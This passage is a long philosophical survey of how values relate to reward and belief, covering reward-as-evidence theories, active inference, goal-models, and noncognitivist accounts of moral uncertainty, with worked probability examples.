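A commenter also objected that tasting escamoles teaches the diner what they are like to eat, and nothing about her values. If she likes them, he added, there may be no answer to whether she "always" liked them. In his view, a teenager's embarrassing ideals are her real values at the time. Maturing changes those values, as it changes wine, rather than revealing ones she always had.

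This objection is strong in the case of food. A defender of the standard model can say that the diner has always valued pleasant tastes for their own sake and has now found out that escamoles have one. She then values escamoles instrumentally, and what she has discovered is an ordinary fact about cause and effect. Another reader similarly suggested that before the meal she did not value escamoles as such but was disposed to like that flavour and texture in most normal circumstances.

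The objection is weaker when nothing about the object comes as a surprise. The man who wanted power may have known exactly how gaining it would harm other people and been wrong only about how much he would mind. Even if he learned only how it feels to gain power that way, that feeling is his own reaction, and it is hard to say how a fact about what he minds differs from a fact about what he values. The remaining objection is that his reaction might have been new. Wentworth and Lorell's view requires that he was disposed to feel that way all along, but if nothing had triggered that disposition, his past rewards would contain no evidence of it.

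### Noise and signal

Wentworth and Lorell want to exclude some rewards as misleading. If half of a television screen turned blue, a viewer would blame a common fault in the set rather than conclude that half of the object on screen had become a blue square. They say that someone who feels a drug rush should reason the same way. Drugs are a well-known way to interfere with reward, so the rush is probably little evidence of what she values.

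A commenter replied that the evidence does not require this conclusion. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. She can say that the illness has disrupted her rewards, or that she values singing when healthy and not when ill. Every observation would be equally probable under both descriptions, so no observation could settle which is right.

Another commenter noted that many people say "I love this drug" rather than that it has hijacked them. On his account, they differ from people who resist the drug in how they feel about *themselves taking it*. People who find that thought unpleasant describe the urge as an intrusion from outside. He gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes her sleepy. At first she blames the pill, but as she gets more tired she decides that she just wants to go to bed. She now treats the urge to sleep as her own, although she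 has learned nothing new about its cause.

Wentworth and Lorell told the second commenter that people's models of the world include themselves, so people can give one value to the drug and another to being someone who takes it. They told the first that uncertainty no evidence could remove is normal. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature, which they infer from the speeds of its particles. A Bayesian who knew the speed of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is useful and meaningful. If two people have the same rewards but draw different conclusions about their values, it is because they began with different priors.

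The comparison with a gas makes the problem look smaller than it is. A litre of air contains so many particles that any reasonable prior leads to practically the same temperature. In the singer's case, more evidence doesn't bring the two views any closer. Her conclusion depends entirely on her prior beliefs about which signals come from her values, and she can't learn those from reward. The diner also relied on such a belief when she assumed that her aversion to insects was not one of her values.

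### Whether acquired goals spoil the evidence

One commenter imagined a person whose brain stops producing reward and who gets a device to program it back in. If she restores her delight in solving problems because she remembers valuing it, the delight can't confirm that she values it, because it depends on what she already believed. Wentworth and Lorell compared her to an engineer who loses a database and refills it from temporary copies. The copies then determine what the database contains, but normally the copies come from it. In the same way, they say, remembered values normally come from reward.

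But milder versions of this case are common. A commenter described a child whose friends prize hard work and who comes to feel good when she does her duty. With other parents, she might have got the same feeling from puzzles. Her pleasure in work is good evidence that she values it now, but poor evidence that she already valued it before she met her friends.

A mathematician who has credence 0.5 that she values proving theorems for its own sake finishes a proof and is delighted. If delight has probability 0.9 when she has this value and 0.3 when she doesn't, her credence should rise to 0.75. But people are often pleased to reach a goal just because they had adopted it. If having the goal would produce delight with probability 0.9 whether or not she has the value, her credence should stay at 0.5, because the goal explains away the delight as the insect aversion explained away the disgust.

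The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on natural and artificial agents, defends a theory close to Wentworth and Lorell's and tries to keep the evidence independent. He begins from reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses a numerical reward to learn what to do. The agent keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect from each situation and corrects it by the error

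δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which gives a reward *r* of 1. At first the mouse expects no reward after the sound, so V(sound) is 0. If the mouse expects nothing further after the cheese, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V(sound) rises to 1. The next time, the error is 0, so V(sound) stays at 1.

In this standard picture, the agent learns from reward and also tries to obtain it. De Font-Reaulx argues that nothing in a human being serves both purposes well. If reward is an innate response to things like food, sex and injury, people can learn from it. But then love and science are only means to that innate reward, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces it, which researchers call *wireheading*. If reward is instead the satisfaction of acquired goals, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children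 flourish, it is a more plausible aim. But people have to learn those goals somehow, and learning needs a target, which the goals were supposed to provide.

His solution is to separate the two jobs. Reward signals are innate and simple, and they are evidence of something else, which he calls *basic value* and which the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this to vision, where a pattern of light on the retina helps the brain judge how far away an object is, although the judgement is about the object and not about the retina. Someone who presses the button is producing misleading evidence for herself, like a person who paints a distant mountain on her own window. (Everitt and Hutter had earlier made a formal proposal, for idealised artificial agents, that also treats reward as evidence in order to avoid wireheading.)

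This view keeps reward independent of acquired goals by assuming that all reward signals are innate. The mathematician's delight must then come from something built in, such as pleasure in solving a problem or in being admired, and her goal is an estimate of where basic value lies. De Font-Reaulx supports the assumption by arguing that acquired goals can't explain how people acquire goals. This shows that *some* reward has to come from elsewhere, but not that acquired goals contribute nothing. To the extent that they do contribute, a person who consults her rewards is partly consulting her existing opinions.

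Innate signals can also mislead. De Font-Reaulx shows that, under certain simplifying conditions, the mouse's learning rule leads to correct estimates if the signal equals basic value on average. If the basic value were healthy eating and the signal responded to sugar, the estimates would never become correct. Wentworth and Lorell would have trouble describing this case. For them, a person's values are whatever pattern best accounts for her rewards, so if sugar has rewarded her consistently all her life, she values sugar.

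But if her rewards don't make healthy eating her basic value, de Font-Reaulx has to explain what does. He defines basic value by its function, as the quantity that motivates a person in proportion to its size, and adds that it need not correspond to anything real. In his example, Kurt does everything for the sake of holiness, and a psychologist can explain all of Kurt's behaviour even if nothing is holy. He says it is a further question whether anything makes estimates of basic value accurate.

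### How a means becomes an end

The psychologist Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, also gives reward a central place in a Bayesian theory, but uses it to explain how people *choose* their deepest values. His "basic values" (a different use of the term from de Font-Reaulx's) are experiences with a built-in emotional quality, including food and pain, but also social experiences such as admiration and contempt. Ultimate values are rules that a person follows in every setting, such as "conquer land" or "be honest".

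Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing among conquest, philosophy and luxury. Alexander expects to spend his time on the battlefield, in the palace and in the public square, and each way of life tells him what to do in each place. On the battlefield, for instance, a conqueror charges and the other two run away. Rigoli assigns each action a probability of bringing reward:

| Way of life | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
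|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If Alexander expects to be in each place equally often, conquest brings reward with probability 0.73, and philosophy and luxury with probability 0.37 each. He then supposes that he has obtained reward and asks which way of life probably led to it. If he starts with no preference among the three, Bayes' rule gives conquest a probability of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. Rigoli's figures are 0.7 for conquest, 0.1 for philosophy and 0.2 for luxury, which are possible only if Alexander favoured some ways of life over others from the start.

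Alexander adopts conquest because it has the highest probability, and from then on he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where luxury would be more rewarding. Rigoli allows that strong cues, like the sight of wine, can distract a person from his ultimate value. He thinks people simplify their decisions by following one good rule and ignoring the details of each situation. He suggests that people pursue a value less vigorously when the probabilities are closer together. Mood depends instead on the probability that the chosen value will bring reward. A penitent who thinks every other way of life leads to hell may therefore pursue suffering with great energy and be miserable.

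In Rigoli's calculation, Alexander assumes a reward he has not yet received, in order to find the rule most likely to produce it. The 0.7 is therefore not a credence that he already values conquest, although it looks like Wentworth and Lorell's kind of credence. He can be wrong about whether conquest will bring admiration, but before he chooses, there is no fact about his ultimate value for him to discover. The process also takes place outside awareness, so he notices a desire to conquer but has no belief about where it came from.

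The two theories therefore differ about someone who keeps pursuing a goal after the rewards have stopped. Suppose Alexander's soldiers no longer admire him and every campaign makes him wretched, but he still wants to conquer. For Rigoli, conquest can still be his ultimate value, because he turned a means into an end. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, he probably has a false or outdated belief about his values. Nobody has yet shown which description fits real people better. Rigoli's paper is a theoretical proposal, and its Alexander example uses invented figures.

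### Values and goodness

In the escamoles example, Wentworth and Lorell write that the diner comes to believe that escamoles "are good". A year later, Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) distinguished a person's values from goodness. He says that the "yumminess" or longing a person feels when she imagines something reveals her values. He uses "goodness" to mean whatever parents, teachers, books and religions tell people they should value. His main example is a gay man in a society that condemns homosexuality. The condemnation rarely changes whom such a man desires, though it may add shame or loneliness.

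Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose work on reward Wentworth and Lorell had drawn on, objected that this leaves out norms that people have absorbed. A twelve-year-old girl may feel real enthusiasm for a style of clothes that she copied from older teenagers and celebrities, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. Wentworth replied that the style is part of her values if the style itself excites her, wherever she got it from. If she is excited by the prospect of being liked instead, she values being liked. This is another case of explaining away, and the distinction is hard to apply because a girl who admires a style and wants to be liked may feel much the same about the clothes whichever of the two excites her.

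Feelings about imagined things can also fail to reflect commitments that people take seriously. Another commenter considers helping sick friends one of his values, but when he pictures buying their groceries and driving them over, he feels no longing and mostly finds the trip annoying. He could conclude that he doesn't value helping, but then "value" would mean something close to desire and would no longer cover the principles that he thinks should govern his desires.

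Wentworth recommends checking whether each moral rule is useful before dropping it, rather than doing whatever feels good at the moment, because many moral rules help people get what they value over a lifetime. He describes Albert, who throws out everything he learned about goodness and ends up without friends, money or a job. He later argued in *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* that people can keep the good parts of conventional goodness without most of the rest. A reader, Trinley Goldenberg, asked how anyone is supposed to pick out the good parts.

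A commenter on the earlier post tested the view with the example of a man who loves torturing animals, though his whole society has taught him that it is wrong. Wentworth answered that the man should take into account that other people hate it and that he probably wants to keep them as friends. He also accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. So a man who learned from his rewards that he values cruelty could reason correctly and reach a true conclusion about himself, but still have no evidence about whether cruelty is wrong.

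## The view that goals and beliefs are the same kind of state

Wentworth and Lorell keep a person's values separate from her beliefs about them. Other researchers think a goal is itself a kind of belief. They draw mainly on active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience. In the AXRP podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit describes it as a very ambitious theory of agency in living systems.

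### Predictions that an agent won't revise

An active inference agent that predicts a warm room but feels cold can either revise the prediction or act to make it true, for example by lighting the stove. If it always revised its predictions, it would come to expect the cold and never light the stove. So the theory requires some predictions to stay fixed even when observations contradict them. In 2025 Richard Ngo described goals as beliefs so rigid that it is easier for the agent to change what it will observe than to change the belief.

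A reader objected that this definition also counts many biases and addictions as goals. For example, a student who is convinced that people dislike her might discount every sign of friendliness and behave so coldly that people do come to dislike her. Her prediction is rigid and she acts in ways that fulfil it, so by Ngo's definition being disliked is one of her goals. A defender could accept this and say that her brain does treat being disliked as a goal, but then "goal" no longer means something she values.

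Working models of active inference represent preferences separately from beliefs instead of relying on rigidity. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes an agent with two sets of probabilities. One contains its beliefs about where each plan would lead, which it updates as it learns. The other is a *preference distribution* over the same outcomes, which stays fixed and represents how things should be for the agent.

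*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes an agent's preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain its planning. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues think this wording invites a mistake that some earlier papers made, which is to equate an agent's preferences with its own model's predictions. On a cold night, an agent may give a warm room a probability of 0.1 if it does nothing, but a preferred probability of 0.8. A single distribution can't contain both numbers, so Champion and colleagues use a *forecast* distribution for what the agent expects and a *target* distribution for what it wants. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) shows how an agent can plan with the same kind of calculation it uses for perception, but only after someone extends its predictive model with a preference prior.

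### Warm and cold

Suppose the target distribution gives warmth a probability of 0.8 and cold 0.2. These numbers alone don't determine what the agent will do, because it could use them in more than one way.

One rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected log-probability. If a plan leads to warmth with probability *q*, its score is

q × ln 0.8 + (1 − q) × ln 0.2

The logarithms are about −0.22 for warmth and −1.61 for cold, and the score is an expected utility with these numbers as the utilities. The score increases with *q*, so the agent prefers being warm for certain to being cold a fifth of the time.

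Another rule is to make the forecast match the target as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is

q × ln(q / 0.8) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / 0.2)

This is 0 when *q* is 0.8 and positive otherwise. An agent that follows this rule will reject a plan that guarantees warmth in favor of one that leaves it cold with probability 0.2.

| Chance of warmth | Expected log-probability (higher is better) | Divergence (lower is better) |
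|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.22 | 0.22 |
| 80% | −0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.92 | 0.22 |

By the divergence rule, certain warmth is exactly as good as a coin toss between warm and cold.

Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, explains the difference with a formula in which the divergence equals the negative of the expected log-probability, minus the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how uncertain they are. Entropy is 0 for a certain outcome, 0.50 for the 80% plan and 0.69 for the coin toss. The divergence rule therefore rewards uncertainty, which Kuhn interprets as keeping future options open. When the agent can see directly whether the room is warm, the entropy is also the amount of information it expects to gain by looking. The agent therefore gets credit for learning the outcome only if it has left that outcome to chance.

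No assignment of utilities to warm and cold could reproduce this behaviour, because expected utility is an average and so a gamble can't be worth more than its best prize. Someone who enjoys an occasional frosty morning has a preference about the week as a whole, which expected utility theory can represent by giving utilities to weeks. The divergence agent, however, prefers the gamble even if it will face the choice only once.

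Rewarding uncertainty can also make an agent perform worse. Torresan and colleagues simulated agents that had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Agents with a definite target square for each step all succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. The others had the final square as their target at every step. Their success rate fell sharply at around the fiftieth episode, and in most later episodes at least 60% of them succeeded. The rate fell because these agents overrated routes they had rarely tried. An agent on a familiar route confidently forecasts that its next square will not be the goal, which is a large mismatch with its target. Its forecast for an unfamiliar route is vague, which is a smaller mismatch.

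### Does active inference include expected utility theory?

Full active inference agents choose plans by their *expected free energy*. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) describes this as a score for how surprising an agent expects its future observations to be, relative to its preferences. One version sums two benefits: the expected log-probability of the observations under the preference distribution and the information the agent expects to gain about the world.

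In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) argue on this basis that active inference includes expected utility theory. The first benefit is an expected utility, and the second adds curiosity, which engineers who build reward-seeking agents often have to add as a separate bonus. They also say that one could in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm that meets their assumptions as an active inference algorithm.

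Kuhn thinks this underrates expected utility theory. One example he examines is a maze with a reward in either the left or the right arm and a sign that shows which. An ordinary utility maximiser that plans two steps ahead will read the sign, although proponents of active inference had said it would be indifferent to it. Suppose a correct guess brings +1, a wrong guess brings −1, and the agent can't leave the arm it has chosen. Guessing then has expected utility 0, while reading the sign and then collecting the reward has utility 1.

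In another version of the maze, the agent can correct a wrong guess. Guessing then brings a total reward of 0 or 2, and reading the sign brings 1 for certain. An agent that values every unit of reward equally is indifferent between the two, but one that values each additional unit less than the last will read the sign. For instance, if its utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and reading the sign has a utility of 1.

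In Kuhn's example, a paraglider chooses between two mountains. He has a 60% chance of reaching the top of the first, which is 1 km high, and a 40% chance of reaching the top of the second, which is 1.5 km high. If he fails, he ends up in a chasm, which counts as 0. The expected height is 0.6 km for both. A cautious utility maximiser prefers the lower mountain, but an active inference agent whose preferences come from the heights is indifferent, because the two plans have the same entropy as well as the same expected height.

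The example is less damaging than it looks, because the preference distribution could be built from the paraglider's own utilities instead of the heights, and the agent would then choose the lower mountain too. Kuhn recognises this but doubts that it fits the philosophy behind active inference, in which agency is meant to follow from physics without assuming subjective tastes. He finds that when an agent can observe its situation fully, an active inference agent makes the same choices as a utility maximiser with a limit on how much it can deliberate, provided both start from the same preferences.

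In the warm and cold example, multiplying both utilities by ten doesn't change how an ordinary utility maximiser behaves. But it raises the odds on warmth in the preference distribution from 4:1 to about 1,000,000:1, so an agent that minimises divergence now aims to be warm with near certainty. Active inference can therefore imitate a utility maximiser as closely as anyone likes if the preferences are extreme enough. With moderate preferences like 0.8 and 0.2, the two theories recommend different choices.

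### Shared concepts

Ngo also argued, in 2025, that expected utility theory treats goals and beliefs as entirely separate, whereas real agents represent both with the same concepts, so when the concepts change, the goals and beliefs change together. This argument for unifying goals and beliefs doesn't depend on either formula.

Suppose a man believes that his bread is natural and has the goal of eating natural food. He then learns how breeders produced modern wheat and decides that "natural" doesn't describe any real group of foods. He now needs to revise both his belief about the bread and his goal. He can't work out the new goal from a utility function written in terms of natural food. Perhaps he should avoid additives, or perhaps he should stop worrying about his diet.

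This is a gap in the standard model, which usually takes the list of possible outcomes as given. But two states can share concepts without being the same kind of state. The question "Is the bread natural?" and the statement "The bread is natural" share concepts, but only the statement can be true. Standard decision theory already lets an agent assign both a credence and a utility to the same proposition.

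In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo argues that if a goal is a model of how the world should be, it makes sense to ask how far the agent's picture of the world is from that goal and whether the gap is shrinking. Ngo thinks these questions make no sense if a goal is a utility function.

Ngo's main example is an artist or architect with an ideal painting or cathedral in mind. A utility function has to give a number to every possible state of the world, so in practice it usually depends on simple features such as how much people consume. The architect's ideal contains much more detail, including how the parts of the building fit together. But she may not be able to use it to score a cathedral that falls short of it, or to decide whether a good chance of one flawed building is better than a small chance of another. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep".

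He compares the architect to a rocket locked on to a target. The rocket keeps checking and correcting its course, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a certain distance in each direction. This kind of steering works best for an agent that is already close to its goal. A school student who wants to run a large company is too far from that position to just steer towards it, so she has to choose between careers by estimating how likely each is to get her there.

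The cathedral example is a good argument that people store some goals as detailed models, but a weaker argument for doing without utilities. If the money runs short, the architect must choose between leaving out the tower and using cheaper stone, and a picture of the perfect cathedral doesn't rank those options. Whatever does rank them acts as a utility function, at least for those two buildings. Ngo calls his idea inchoate and grants that agents also have to select among options.

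He suggests that the standards people use for such selections come from their identities, such as "I'm a good person" or "I'm successful". People adjust their lives to keep these descriptions true, so "I'm successful" is both a belief and a goal, which makes it one of the best examples for the view that the two are the same kind of state. People also hold such beliefs badly, because they look away from evidence that might disprove them. When a reader asked what makes some identities preferable to others, the answer was that they fit a person's earlier identities, which go back to what the brain rewarded. That may explain where an identity came from, but it gives no reason to think the identity is a good one to have.

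### What cold weather is evidence for

The main objection to treating goals as beliefs is that they respond differently to the same observation. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that a room is warm. Its thermometer reads "cold" 10% of the time in a warm room and 90% of the time in a cold one. It now reads "cold", and by Bayes' rule the agent's credence in warmth should fall to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

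The agent's preferred probability of warmth stays at 0.8, and that is why it lights the stove. If it conditionalized its preference on the reading as well, the 0.8 would fall to about 0.31, and it would now prefer the cold. An agent like this would come to want whatever it got. (Philosophers describe this contrast between belief and desire as a difference in direction of fit.)

Even strong priors give way to enough evidence, which is a problem for a defender who might say that a goal is a belief with a prior so strong that a single reading hardly affects it. If the agent began with odds of a million to 1 that the room was warm, seven independent "cold" readings would bring its credence below 0.2, but people who have been cold for a week still want to be warm. Also, an agent that was almost certain that the room was warm would see no need to light the stove.

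Another possible reply is that agents can learn their preferences. Torresan and colleagues say that designers generally have to specify the preference distribution in advance, which they compare to designing a reward function, but they also mention methods for learning it from experience. In a simple version, the agent might start with a record of eight warm days and two cold ones, which gives warmth a preferred probability of 0.8. After ten more cold days, that probability falls to 8/20, or 0.4. This is sound Bayesian learning, but the agent has learned how often it is warm. A prisoner who wanted freedom a little less after every day in his cell would be learning in the same way, and he would learn nothing about whether freedom is worth wanting.

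Da Costa and colleagues offer the most literal sense in which a preference could be a prediction. They begin with a probability distribution over everything that an organism and its surroundings might do. The agent's predictions are the probabilities of what will happen given a particular course of action. Its preferences are the probabilities of what will happen when no action is specified. A preferred probability of 0.8 for warmth then means that an organism of this kind, with this history, ends up warm 80% of the time. Observations of the organism are evidence about this number, and someone could be wrong about it. But if a smoker who wants to quit has gone back to cigarettes nine times out of ten, then by this method he prefers to go back, and he would reasonably answer that the figure describes his habits.

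The shared format does open goals to one kind of rational criticism, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. An example from Champion and colleagues can be applied to a poor thermometer that reads correctly only 60% of the time. Suppose an agent's target is for the thermometer to read "warm" with probability 0.8. Even if the room were certainly warm, the probability of a "warm" reading would be only 0.6. To match the target, the room would have to be warm with probability 2 and cold with probability −1, which is impossible. The agent's belief about the thermometer therefore shows that it can't fully achieve this target. But this test gives the agent no reason to want warmth rather than cold, because a target of 0.6 for "cold" readings would pass it just as a target of 0.6 for "warm" readings would.

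Ngo's own proposals from 2025 treat goals and beliefs differently. He pictured a mind as a collection of parts that disagree with one another. To settle disagreements about what will happen, he suggested something like a betting market, in which the parts that predict well gain influence. He suggested a vote for disagreements about values, on the grounds that values have no true outcome to check them against.

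### Why people tell the two apart

In *We Need To Explain Why Humans Differentiate Goals and Beliefs*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski accepts that people sometimes confuse "should" with "probably is", and "bad" with "weird". He accepts that this is some evidence for theories on which values come from minimising prediction error, but he has another explanation for part of it. People have spent a long time improving their common practices, so what is common tends to be good, and it makes sense for the mind to group the two together.

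But people also distinguish goals from beliefs, and Demski thinks a theory that makes them one thing has to explain why. Suppose a woman says "the office will be warm on Monday", and her colleague can't tell whether this is a forecast or a demand. He can leave his jumper at home if it is a forecast, but he should ring the caretaker if it is a demand. According to Demski, someone who predicts a thing tends to plan only for cases where it is true, whereas someone who wants it pays close attention to the cases where it is false. People also accuse each other of wishful thinking, which would be hard to recognise as a mistake if wanting and expecting were the same.

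A defender of the view suggested that people have separate words for goals and beliefs because they notice them in different ways. In this account, people notice goals when signals go out that produce speech or movement, while beliefs stay inside the mind. Demski answered that goals and beliefs combine to produce action, and that neither is closer to action than the other. Someone can have a nearly impossible goal and never act on it, and someone who is suddenly frightened can jump because of what she believes.

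A commenter on Ngo's goal-models post described a type of program that shows what can go wrong when an agent plans by assuming success. The program learns to predict how recorded games unfold, then plays by predicting the next move on the assumption that the player will eventually win. It often plays reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose players in the records tried a popular move 900 times and won 450 of those games, and tried a rare move 100 times and won 90. The popular move accounts for 83% of the 540 wins, so a program that assumes a win will usually predict that move, even though the rare move wins 90% of the time and the popular one 50%. To choose well, the program has to estimate how likely a win is after each move, which it can't do while assuming a win.

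Champion and colleagues' two distributions suggest an answer to Demski. An agent needs a forecast that allows for failure and a target that failure doesn't change, so it has good reason to keep track of which is which. On this answer, though, a distribution is a belief or a goal because of how the agent uses it, and an engineer could store the target as a list of utilities without losing the distinction.

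## The view that values are not beliefs

Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their *direction of fit*. A belief should change to fit the world, whereas someone who has a desire tries to change the world to fit it. Suppose a surveyor and a builder have identical drawings of a house, but the house has a window where the drawings show a wall. The surveyor should correct her drawing, which is like a belief, but the builder should correct the house, because the builder's drawing is like a desire.

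David Hume thought people could use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but that only passion could make them want anything. A man who learns that his well is poisoned stops drinking from it because he wants to stay alive. If he didn't care whether he lived, knowing about the poison wouldn't make him stop.

In *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*, Björnsson and McPherson explain how Hume's view supports noncognitivism. Someone who judges that she morally ought to do something usually seems motivated to do it. If beliefs can't motivate by themselves and moral judgements can, then moral judgements must involve some desire-like attitude. On this view, Alice's conclusion that she must give her £20 away is at least partly a state that moves her towards giving. We can ask how strong that state is, but asking how probable it is makes no more sense than asking how probable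 the builder's drawing is.

Cognitivists reply that people can make moral judgments without being motivated by them. A depressed man may judge that he ought to visit his neighbour but feel no inclination to go. Perhaps Alice's conclusion is a belief, and a separate desire to do the right thing motivates her. Some philosophers think that certain beliefs can motivate people without such a desire, though a proof by David Lewis limits how closely desires can match beliefs about goodness.

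Direction of fit alone can't settle whether moral judgements are beliefs. If there is a fact about whether Alice must give, her judgement should change to fit it, as the surveyor's drawing should, but otherwise it has nothing to fit. So people have to know whether there are moral facts before they can say which drawing her judgement resembles.

### Taking someone's word for it

Another argument against cognitivism combines two claims that Hills (2015) finds plausible in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*. The first is that beliefs should respond to evidence, including what reliable people say. If a tax expert says how much money a 1% rise in sales tax would bring in, a listener should check her credentials and then believe her. The second is that moral judgements should not respond in this way to *pure moral testimony*, a bare statement that something is right or wrong. If the expert says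 that raising sales tax is wrong, the listener should ask for her reasons and make up his own mind. If both claims are true, moral judgements are not ordinary beliefs.

Hills thinks moral judgements should respond to facts about who pays the tax, and to arguments and thought experiments. Her view about testimony therefore can't be explained by saying that nobody has any access to moral truth, because then listening to a moral expert's arguments would be as pointless as trusting her. Nor can the explanation be that other people are always unreliable, since some of them are surely better judges of some moral questions than the listener is.

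Hills's own explanation is that someone who defers may lack moral understanding. Suppose a man's seriously ill friend asks him for help to die. The man consults a priest whose judgement he rightly trusts, and does what the priest says. He may know what is right, but he doesn't understand why, so he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Hills thinks a fully virtuous person would respond to those reasons. She makes exceptions for children, who have to take some moral claims on trust before they can think for themselves, and for adults who lack the necessary experience.

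Hills's view of moral testimony conflicts with moral Bayesianism. In Vallinder's model, Ruth's credence that eating meat is gravely wrong rises from 0.6 to about 0.78 when a trusted friend tells her that it is. According to Hills, the friend's word alone should not normally change Ruth's judgement. But a Bayesian can accept much of what Hills says about virtue. Ruth can raise her credence and then ask for the friend's reasons, because understanding is also worth having. If she refuses to raise it, she is ignoring testimony that she considers more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

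Hills proposes a second belief-like state, which she calls a *ulief*, rather than adopting noncognitivism. A ulief can be true or false and serve as a premise in an argument, but it aims at understanding rather than knowledge, so pure testimony doesn't affect it. Ruth could then have an ordinary belief that eating meat is gravely wrong, based on her friend's word, and a ulief that it isn't, based on her own thinking. Hills accepts that such conflicts are possible.

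Hills suggests that a belief and a ulief may have conflicted in Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which 65% of participants obeyed orders to give another person what they thought were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Perhaps they believed on the experimenter's authority that it was acceptable to go on, while the screams gave them a ulief that it was wrong. As Hills recognises, they may instead have had a single belief that conflicted with a desire not to hurt anyone. That explanation doesn't need a new kind of mental state. Her argument therefore modestly supports the view that values are not beliefs. At most, it excludes one kind of evidence from moral judgement, and moral judgements could still be true.

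### Looking for certitude in a belief about facts

In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor interprets statements like "I believe that lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as expressions of moral uncertainty. Noncognitivists need to explain this uncertainty without appealing to moral beliefs. As Michael Smith argued, the strength of a single feeling can't represent both how sure someone is that eating meat is wrong and how wrong they think it would be.

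One solution is to add a belief about an ordinary fact. Suppose Ruth disapproves of anything that causes great suffering, and has credence 0.6 that eating meat does so. The strength of her disapproval then represents the importance of the wrong, and the 0.6 represents her certitude. But this treats her doubt as a factual one about the effects of farming. Ruth could know exactly how much animals suffer and still be unsure how much their suffering matters, which philosophers call *fundamental* moral uncertainty.

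James Lenman's account adds a belief about an improved version of Ruth who is fully informed and thinks clearly. Ruth wants to act as this improved Ruth would wish. Her certitude is her credence of 0.6 that the improved Ruth would disapprove of eating meat, and importance is how strong that disapproval would be.

In a chapter based on earlier work by Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson, MacAskill and colleagues object that the fundamental uncertainty is still missing. Suppose a psychologist convinces Ruth that the improved Ruth would definitely disapprove of eating meat. On Lenman's account, Ruth is now certain that eating meat is wrong. But she can still wonder whether the disapproval of a well-informed, clever person shows that anything is wrong. Lenman can't answer by defining the improved Ruth as someone with good moral judgement, because Ruth's belief about her would then be a moral belief,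 which he was trying to do without.

Michael Ridge tried to close this gap in 2007. He made certitude depend on Ruth's credence about what an ideal adviser would approve of and on how strongly she wants to do what the adviser approves of, compared with her other desires. Suppose her desire to follow the adviser has strength 6 and her other desires average 4, a ratio of 1.5. She then falls in love, which raises the average to 8 and cuts the ratio to 0.75. On Ridge's account she is now less sure of all her moral judgements, although she has learned nothing about right and wrong. If he used the absolute strength of the desire instead, falling in love would make no difference, but a depression that weakened all her desires would make her less sure of all her moral judgements.

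Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up this account. He adds that under it, a man who met his ideal adviser and was dazzled by the adviser's appearance would become more confident in all his moral judgements.

John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder compare some moral doubt to doubt about how to apply a loosely defined word. Suppose Ruth calls an act wrong if it has enough of several features, such as causing pain, breaking a promise or treating someone as a mere tool. Eating meat has some of these features and lacks others, so she hesitates, as she might over whether to call a man with thinning hair bald. Ridge replies that the two kinds of hesitation feel quite different. People agonise over moral questions because they think there is something left to find out, but Ruth doesn't think this about the man's baldness once she has had a good look at his head.

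Eriksson and Francén Olinder also discuss people who know exactly how their moral standards apply and still doubt them. They say these people mistake their attitudes for descriptions of the world, and so think the attitudes could be inaccurate. *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (Bykvist and Olson, 2017) rejects both proposals and argues that the comparison with loosely defined words has the same problem as earlier accounts.

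### Being for blaming

Noncognitivists can look for a second scale in the attitude itself instead of adding a belief. Sepielli (2012) does this in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, using an idea that the philosopher Mark Schroeder developed to solve a puzzle about the word "not".

If thinking that murder is wrong means disapproving of it, then thinking that murder is not wrong presumably means tolerating it. But it is hard to say why disapproval and toleration are inconsistent, since they are two different attitudes to the same thing. Schroeder replaces them with one attitude, *being for*, that can have different objects. Someone who thinks murder is wrong is for blaming people for it, and someone who thinks it is not wrong is for not blaming people for it. These are inconsistent because nobody can both blame people for murder and not blame them for it. The puzzle is part of the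 *Frege–Geach problem* of how moral words work inside longer sentences if they express attitudes. Sepielli argues that any version of noncognitivism that has a chance of solving this problem can also answer Smith.

On his account, Ruth is strongly for blaming people mildly when they tell small lies, and moderately for blaming people severely when they eat meat. Her certitude is how strongly she is for the blame, and importance is how severe the blame is. These are the two scales Smith asked for. Makins (2021) notes in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that Julia Staffel also built an account of moral doubt on Schroeder's idea in 2019.

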